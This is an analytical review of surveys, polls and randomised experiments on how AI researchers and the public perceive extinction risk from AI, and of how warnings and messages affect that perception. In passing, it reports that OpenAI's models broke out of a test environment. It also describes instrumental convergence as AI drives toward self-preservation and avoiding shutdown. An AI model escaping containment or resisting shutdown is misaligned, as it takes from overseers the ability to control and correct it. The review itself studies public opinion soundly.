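O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% result on the open question a "corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They say that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern people instead of speculating about future ones.

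But we can learn almost nothing from a person's top worry about how likely they think the other dangers are. If all 3,718 people gave extinction a 5% chance and thought widespread misinformation was nearly certain, they could all name misinformation as their top worry, and existential risk would score zero.

Researchers in the UCL survey answered very differently when they picked harms from a list than when they named a single worry. Use of data without consent was among the three harms they picked most often from the list, but when they could name only one worry, 4.0% of answers mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. This doesn't mean that researchers dismiss privacy, and the same caution applies to existential risk, which scored not far below it. Scores were low in general because the answers were spread over 51 categories, which averaged 2.7% each.

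The UCL team could reply that extinction is a special case because the stakes are so large. A 5% chance that everyone dies means 400 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. If researchers believed the chance was that large, more of them should have named extinction as their main worry. About half the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Even in that group, only about 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Many researchers who say 5% may have given a number only because someone asked for one.

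That is a fair challenge to the probability surveys, but it assumes people worry in proportion to expected deaths, and they often don't. Gowers, for example, long worried more about climate change than about AI. People may also avoid thinking about a danger because it is too vague, distant or unpleasant.

The open question measures salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Extinction evidently has low salience among AI researchers, so they are unlikely to raise it unprompted with students, journalists or officials. A member of the public who met a few of them at random would probably hear about misuse, fake news and jobs. A survey could ask the open question first and then ask the same people for the probability of extinction. This would show how many of those who give 5% or more had named extinction unprompted.

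The claim that researchers see AI as a normal technology needs more support than a list of worries. Someone can worry most about misinformation today and still expect superintelligence in ten years. Respondents were divided on whether AGI is inevitable, with 51% agreeing, 24% disagreeing and the rest taking neither side, and the survey did not define the term. How much attention a danger deserves depends on its size and on what people could do about it, so a count of worries isn't enough to support the recommendation.

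O'Donovan and colleagues also say their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people further away. But they had no answers from investors or politicians, the obvious groups to compare with researchers, and the outsiders they had figures for, the UK public, were much less enchanted with AI than the researchers were. They are more careful elsewhere, warning against reading too much into the results and acknowledging that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to represent the whole field.

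### What researchers expected in 2024

The answers in the UCL survey were 20 months old when the paper came out in March 2026. Tech Brew points out that the team did its fieldwork before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The fieldwork also took place two years before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and before hundreds of staff at frontier companies warned about automated AI research. Researchers may worry about different things now, and this survey can't show whether they do.

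A survey's age matters especially for answers that depend on what AI can do. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Together with the UCL result, this suggests that many researchers expected AGI to arrive eventually but by some other route, which would have made the dangers seem further off. Of the AAAI members surveyed, 77% gave designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly.

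The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and compared their views with those of the American public. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts were more optimistic about AI, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

### Do the unworried know the arguments?

One explanation for low concern is that many AI researchers have never studied the case for extinction. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking people how well they knew certain AI safety terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% (111) took part. Two-thirds were academics, and about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study.

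The least familiar terms included "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of it. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem.

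People who knew the terms were somewhat more worried. Another term on the list was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

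The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. For the alignment problem, the best-known of the safety terms, the correlation was −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. Safety researchers alone could have produced much of the pattern, because they knew the terms and were far less likely to call the risks overstated. On a five-point scale of agreement with that statement, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27.

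Respondents can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, although most barely knew the phrase. A sceptic could also reverse the argument, since the safety researchers knew slightly less than their colleagues about some technical parts of machine learning.

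If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading the arguments should change minds, and Field tested this in a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and people reacted much the same way to Aschenbrenner's text as to the *Wired* article. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested the effect of reading only a few pages, which is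 a poor substitute for studying the subject.

About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so the respondents were not simply divided into the worried and the dismissive. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% but keeps hearing estimates of 50% could consistently hold both views.

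### Interviews about automated research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

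This result is hard to compare with UCL's 3% because the two groups were chosen very differently. The team invited 182 people, many of whom they found by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" or looking through relevant conference workshops. They recruited another ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. People who have written about a subject usually think it is important. The interviews were also about automated research from the start, so participants did not have to bring it up themselves.

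Participants worried most often that power would become concentrated and that AI-driven progress would accelerate out of public view. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Some pointed out that selling access would help a company's competitors, and that computing power used to serve customers can't be used for research. A startup founder disagreed, saying that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue.

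Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at frontier companies, possibly because company staff see unreleased models, or because people who expect such growth are keener to work where it would happen. Participants were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if a company crossed them, but almost all favoured more transparency. For some results, Field and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts by position, so those counts depend partly on how accurately it classified them.

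None of these findings is an estimate of extinction risk. A participant could call automated research one of the most severe risks only because it might put one company in control of the economy.

### Slowing down

A survey reported in November 2026 found majority support for slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

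The result may be a smaller change than it seems. When Field asked when humanity should build AGI, 42% said "eventually, but not soon" and 7% said never, so nearly half of that group already did not want it built soon. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who would like a few more months of testing with people who want a permanent ban.

| Population | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
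| 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | The one thing that most worries you about AI (3,718 answers) | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
| The same 4,260 | June–July 2024 | Balance of risks and benefits | 87% benefits greater or balanced, 9% risks greater |
| 111 AI experts | Published January 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |
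| 1,013 AI experts | Published April 2025 | Effects and regulation of AI | More optimistic than the public, but both want more regulation |
| 475 AAAI members | Published 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| 2,352 AI scientists | Published 2025 | Perceived risks and benefits | 41% see both as high |
| 25 researchers, interviewed | August–September 2025 | Risks of automating AI research | 20 call it one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |
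| AI researchers | Reported November 2026 | Pace of frontier development | More than half favour slowing or stopping |

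## What the public believed before September 2026

On 2 June 2023, three days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) began surveying Americans about it. From 2,407 responses, adjusted to be representative, the team estimated that 59% of US adults agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed.

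People who disagreed did not necessarily think AI was safe. The team later asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, often naming climate change. About 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 9% said people would keep AI under control, and 3% called the danger science fiction. Researchers might persuade someone who thinks AI is not a threat yet by explaining how soon they expect it to become one. That explanation would be less persuasive to someone who accepts the risk but would rather governments worked on climate change.

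Rethink Priorities also asked people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, three times the median that AI Impacts got from researchers a few months later, even though the researchers' question also covered disempowerment. But the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people put the chance at exactly zero. Some very high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. The team warned that people who give a percentage may not fully grasp what it implies, and another result from the same poll supports this. About 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, a surprisingly low level of worry given the 15% median. The distant date may explain part of this, since many of the adults in the survey do not expect to be alive in 2100.

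In a poll two months earlier, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 42% and AI got 4%, the lowest share among the five specific causes listed.

### One question over three years

Pollsters usually ask about AI in new words each time, and comparable data over many years are rare, as Our World in Data points out. YouGov, a polling company, has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The results are the best available baseline for judging later changes in opinion:

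| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The series began when YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter. Later samples were much smaller. Concern had fallen slightly when YouGov (2023) asked again in November, and a year later MarketingProfs reported the series low of 36%. Concern then recovered. YouGov (2025) reported a six-point rise between March and June, and YouGov (2026) reported the latest figure.

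American concern about extinction was therefore about the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023. The one-sentence statement, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the call to prohibit superintelligence all appeared in between. They may still have had an effect, for example by reversing a decline that would otherwise have continued. The first poll also coincided with unusually heavy news coverage, so its result may be a high starting point. But the polls give no evidence that three years of public warnings produced a lasting increase in concern.

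The series also shows how much opinion can move without an obvious cause. None of the major open letters appeared during the period of the spring 2025 rise. The recent polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so some of the rise may be chance. A similar rise after a new warning would be weak evidence that the warning had caused it.

Broader attitudes to AI followed a similar path. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then changed little up to June 2025, when it was 50%. The rise coincided with both the arrival of ChatGPT and the 2023 letters, so it is hard to say how much either contributed.

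People's feelings about AI in general may partly shape their answers to a question about extinction. The two attitudes are still distinct, because older people seem to dislike AI more than younger people do but worry less about extinction. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

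### The poll in which a majority expected destruction

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Of the respondents, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity (34% "somewhat likely" and 20% "very likely"). The interviews began the day after the Future of Life Institute released its superintelligence statement, but without an earlier poll using the same question, nobody can tell whether the statement affected the result.

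The rest of the poll suggests that many of the 53% did not hold a settled belief in extinction. Every prediction on the list won a majority, including the hopeful one that AI would help to cure cancer and stop climate change. About 61% said AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must have said both, though the two answers are hard to reconcile. Just before these questions, only 47% had said AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity without calling its effect mostly negative.

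The question about destruction had no reported "not sure" option, while 13% were unsure about AI's effect on humanity. People with no opinion may have settled for "somewhat likely", especially as the question set no time limit. The 53% would include anyone who expects AI to destroy humanity, whether next year or in ten thousand years.

### How far the wording moves the answer

Two polls from April 2023 show how much a question's time limit can affect the answers. YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race, without giving a date, and 44% said it was at least somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities set time limits, and 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The polls used different panels and answer scales, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap between them. But Rethink Priorities asked the same people about both periods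 on the same scale, and the share more than doubled with the longer one.

Other wordings produce an even wider range:

| What the question asked Americans | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes |
| Whether AI will destroy humanity at some point | October 2025 | 53% likely |
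| Whether AI will end the human race, with no date | April 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Whether AI will cause extinction within 50 years | April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Whether AI will cause extinction within 10 years | April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which cause of extinction is most likely | April 2023 | 4% chose AI |

The highest figures, from a YouGov poll covered in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), are for a question people could answer yes to even if they thought the danger was remote. The lowest figure is for a comparison of risks, and someone could think AI quite likely to cause extinction but nuclear war even more likely to. All six results can be accurate, but a headline saying Americans "fear AI extinction" could be based on any of them.

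The question "How concerned are you?" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a respondent could take it to mean how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Nearly everyone would find human extinction bad, so people who read the question the second way could report high concern even if they think extinction will never happen.

People seem to report more concern when a question names a particular danger. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, 43% were concerned. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it, although anyone concerned about either should also be concerned about the end of the human race. AI researchers made a similar mistake when they gave loss of control a higher probability than the broader category that includes it. In another survey,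 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. Some of the concern about AI may therefore be general unease about technology.

The answer choices also affect the results. In Gallup's poll, 39% said AI does more harm than good, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac reported only more harm, more good, and no opinion, and it asked about people's day-to-day lives instead of society. The rise in Quinnipiac's figure from 44% in April 2025 to 55% is better evidence that opinion changed than the gap between the two polls.

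Some changes in wording make very little difference. Critics of YouGov's first poll in April 2023 said its earlier questions had primed people to worry by mentioning AI overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society and humanity". In its second poll, YouGov removed or moved those questions and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were concerned. YouGov also randomly assigned people one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it described the pause letter and its signers' fears, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. This small experiment suggests that briefly mentioning experts' warnings adds little to support for a pause, at least among people who may already have heard about the letter.

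### Support for regulation

In polls, most Americans favoured stricter rules for AI. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research, while 25% opposed it. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

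In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75% of respondents wanted more AI regulation and 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, so at least 30% wanted more regulation for reasons other than extinction. Because most people already support regulation, researchers who disclose their fears may have little effect on overall support, but they might still affect how strict people want the rules to be.

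Groups that campaign on AI sponsor some of the most detailed polls. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted about three weeks before the institute released its superintelligence statement. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. On "superhuman AI", 64% said companies should wait to build it until they could confirm it was safe and controllable, or should never build it, including the 30% who chose never.

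After reading a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", 66% of respondents said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to build it. However, they found nearly every argument persuasive. Extinction was no more convincing than several less extreme dangers, such as concentration of power (65%), and 67% said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to go ahead.

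The AI Policy Institute favours stronger regulation of advanced AI and describes its research as independent. In its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's depended on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Campaigners on either side could therefore cite the poll selectively. The institute's broader finding, that most people want some regulation, is more secure because YouGov and Quinnipiac, which had no campaign to support, found much the same.

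The institute also found that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Few people would object to that condition, and the question listed none of its possible drawbacks. A legislator can learn very little from such agreement about how voters would react if a pause delayed new medicines or let another country take the lead.

### How much it was on people's minds

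The public, like researchers, seems to have thought little about extinction by AI. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 72% of Americans said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about AI, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot. The team had no comparable figures for other issues, so it could not tell whether this level of worry was unusually low.

YouGov's spring 2026 survey compared extinction with more familiar dangers. It found that 63% of respondents were very concerned about misleading deepfake videos and recordings, 54% about the loss of privacy, 45% about AI replacing human jobs, and only 18% about the end of the human race. Extinction ranked below all fifteen other possible effects on the list, the lowest of which was the reinforcement of social biases at 37%. The public's order of worries was much like the one University College London found among AI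 researchers.

AI also ranked below older threats as a cause of extinction. When YouGov (2025) let Americans choose up to three likely causes in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% robots or AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% to 12%), perhaps because many more Democrats used one of their choices on climate change.

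YouGov had asked Britons about causes of human extinction for six years before YouGov (2023) reported a sudden 10-point increase in the share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. About 17% chose AI or robots that year. The increase followed the one-sentence statement and is the clearest sign in these polls that public warnings may have changed what people believe. But ChatGPT had become famous over the same period, so the increase can't all be attributed to the warnings.

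A survey that lists dangers can remind people of ones they would not have thought of themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. AI was mentioned by 9%, climate change by 58%, nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction by 42%, and pandemics by 37%. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such dangers, had earlier asked a similar question and found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

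The drop from 17% to 9% is more striking because the open question should have produced higher percentages than YouGov's list. Most people in the British survey gave three answers, while those who chose from the list seem to have picked about two. The figure for climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may find extinction by AI plausible only when someone mentions it, or may leave it out because they fear looking silly.

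An earlier result gives the second explanation a little support. People who hide an embarrassing belief may still attribute it to others. In April 2023, the think tank asked Americans to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they believed it themselves. People may have guessed badly, but the small gap suggests that not many Americans were hiding this belief.

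Very few people protested. A march against AI in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people, in a city with roughly seven million adults. If Londoners resemble other Britons, more than 600,000 of them would list AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Most of them may think extinction from any cause very unlikely, since respondents to the British survey named three causes without being asked how probable they were. Some may think extinction likely but doubt that a march would make any difference.

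## Randomised experiments on messages about extinction risk

The polls cannot show how far three years of warnings changed people's minds, because the warnings, ChatGPT and heavy news coverage all arrived at about the same time. A randomised experiment can isolate the effect of a message. Researchers randomly choose who sees it, then ask everyone the same questions. The groups start out alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. The survey of a Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no randomly assigned comparison group.

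A warning might change whether people believe AI could kill everyone, which policies they support, or whether they act on the risk. An effect on one doesn't imply an effect on the others. For example, someone could become more worried after reading a frightening article but support the same laws as before.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

After the 2023 warnings, critics said talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The journal *Nature* made this criticism in an editorial, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

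*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

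Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in quality of writing.

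Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

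| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
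| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale, the same average change as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one step and the rest had not moved. The third experiment produced nearly the same result on the same scale. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the width of the scale and could be due to chance.

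It is less clear what these readers came to believe, because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, and a person can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they later asked about each separately. But they don't give an estimate of how much the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of catastrophe within ten years, which would have been the closest thing to a p(doom).

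Six of the seven results were increases in ratings of immediate risks, which should have fallen if extinction warnings distracted people. Most of the increases were too small to distinguish from zero. The exception was the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment, which did not recur in the third. The third experiment's unadjusted P-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely among the Americans in that sample. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. People in every group still rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

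This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or fake news. However, the critics were also worried about newspapers' front pages and legislators' time. These are limited, so attention to one danger can displace another, whereas a participant can rate every danger highly. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

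Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so these experiments don't show whether the extra concern lasted. They also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second experiment asked about AI policies, but their article covers only the distraction hypothesis and the ratings relevant to it.

### Fear, hope and support for rules

One small study measured all three outcomes after people read about AI catastrophe. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused only on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce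 it, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article had the largest effect on belief and the hopeful one the smallest. Asked to rate existential risk from AI on a seven-point scale, 9% of the frightening article's readers chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". If the four groups were about equal in size, the increase of seven percentage points in "extremely high" answers has a margin of error of about four points, so the true effect could be as small as three points or as large as eleven.

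The articles ranked differently on support for policy. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. People who read either the frightening or the hopeful article were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. These effects were small, and intending to have a conversation is a weak form of action.

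Johanna also tried to explain the results. Readers who felt more fear, or who thought regulation would work, supported regulation more. The study randomised which article people read but not their reactions to it, so these links are correlations, and something else could have caused both the reactions and the support. For instance, people who already favour regulation probably find it easier to believe that it works. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that each tone had only one article, so any other difference between the articles might have caused the results. Johanna admitted having "tested too many things without robust hypotheses".

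A warning also has little room to increase support for regulation in general, since 70% of Americans already favoured such an agency in 2023. A pause had less support, but describing the pause letter barely raised support for one in YouGov's small experiment that year. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, asked several questions in more than one form in June 2026 and reports that support for oversight persisted in each form.

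A much larger study is sometimes relevant here but easy to misread. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each regulation put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The study combined these features at random, so it can show which ones make a regulation more popular. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety first than one that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other two features.

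The preference for safety was stronger among people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg measured how risky people thought AI was but did not try to change it, so their result does not show that making people see AI as riskier would make them want safer rules. People who distrust new technology may both see more risk and prefer caution, and a message that raised their estimate of the risk might not change which policy they chose. None of the three areas concerned extinction.

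### Do the arguments persuade?

A newspaper headline states a conclusion but gives very little reason to accept it. To find out whether the arguments for that conclusion persuade people, researchers have to show different arguments to different people and see which ones change their estimates of extinction risk.

AI Impacts, the project behind the large surveys of researchers, ran four rough, informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round, and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the probability again. One argument was a dummy, presented as a reason why AI might threaten humanity but saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music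 production.

65% of people gave the same probability both times, while 20% (roughly 100 people) raised theirs and 15% (roughly 75) lowered it. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their answers at random, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in fifteen. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts doesn't say how it decided which text each person read, and calls the project a "small and scrappy poll".

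The dummy argument ranked third from last of the eleven at raising participants' probability estimates, which is about where a dummy should rank, but participants rated it the third most compelling. People who call an argument compelling do not seem to mean that it changed their minds. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

The best-performing arguments were about familiar human failures, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast to manage. Arguments about a new kind of agent with its own goals, which are central to Yudkowsky and Soares's case, did less well. With only about 45 people for each argument, the ranking could easily change if someone repeated the poll.

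In an earlier version, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 people who saw both, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The sample is tiny, but the finding is important if it holds up, because people outside an experiment usually hear the other side. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to test whether people were responding merely to the existence of an objection.

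Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got far more encouraging figures from a pilot study. A hundred Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts. One was about experts' views, one explained why AI might take its goals too literally, one used an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

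These percentages are so high mainly because Wilson asked readers how the text had affected them, which invites polite answers. AI Impacts instead asked participants for a number before and after the reading, and two-thirds gave the same number both times. Wilson's study also had no control group, and twenty of its hundred readers were friends and family. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest for both concern and support for regulation, but the differences among the four texts were well within the range of chance (P = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation).

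People who know more about AI are no easier to persuade with a few pages of text. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts barely changed their views after a short reading, and some explained what had put them off. One saw "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending trends into the future. Such objections target particular steps in the argument, so a longer text might answer them.

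### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take extinction risk seriously, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They ran their message test as campaigners, working for organisations that want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but that most may then dismiss it.

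An experiment in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly drawn messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, and like it because people can't give every message top marks.

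Jobs ranked first, with children close behind. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues call this "experimental validation", but their method can only rank messages. It has no control group and does not measure people's beliefs or behaviour before and after. If 10% of people would sign a petition without any message, 20% after a message about jobs and 18% after one about extinction, the extinction message would rank lower despite working nearly as well. The ranking would look the same if no message made anyone sign. The dummy argument about music also shows that the messages people call compelling may not be the ones that affect them.

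The results also fit the recommendations less closely than the paper's title suggests. Messages about mental health scored below average, mostly because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist, and the test did not include relationships as a theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk even though both concern mass death, so an aversion to thinking about death can't fully explain the difference. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This may make it harder to start a political movement with messages about jobs.

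All of this is consistent with the randomised experiments. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines make people somewhat more concerned about catastrophe, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans think other subjects would influence them more than extinction would. A campaigner who wants votes for a bill also has different needs from a researcher who wants the public to know what researchers believe.

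### Does it matter who gives the warning?

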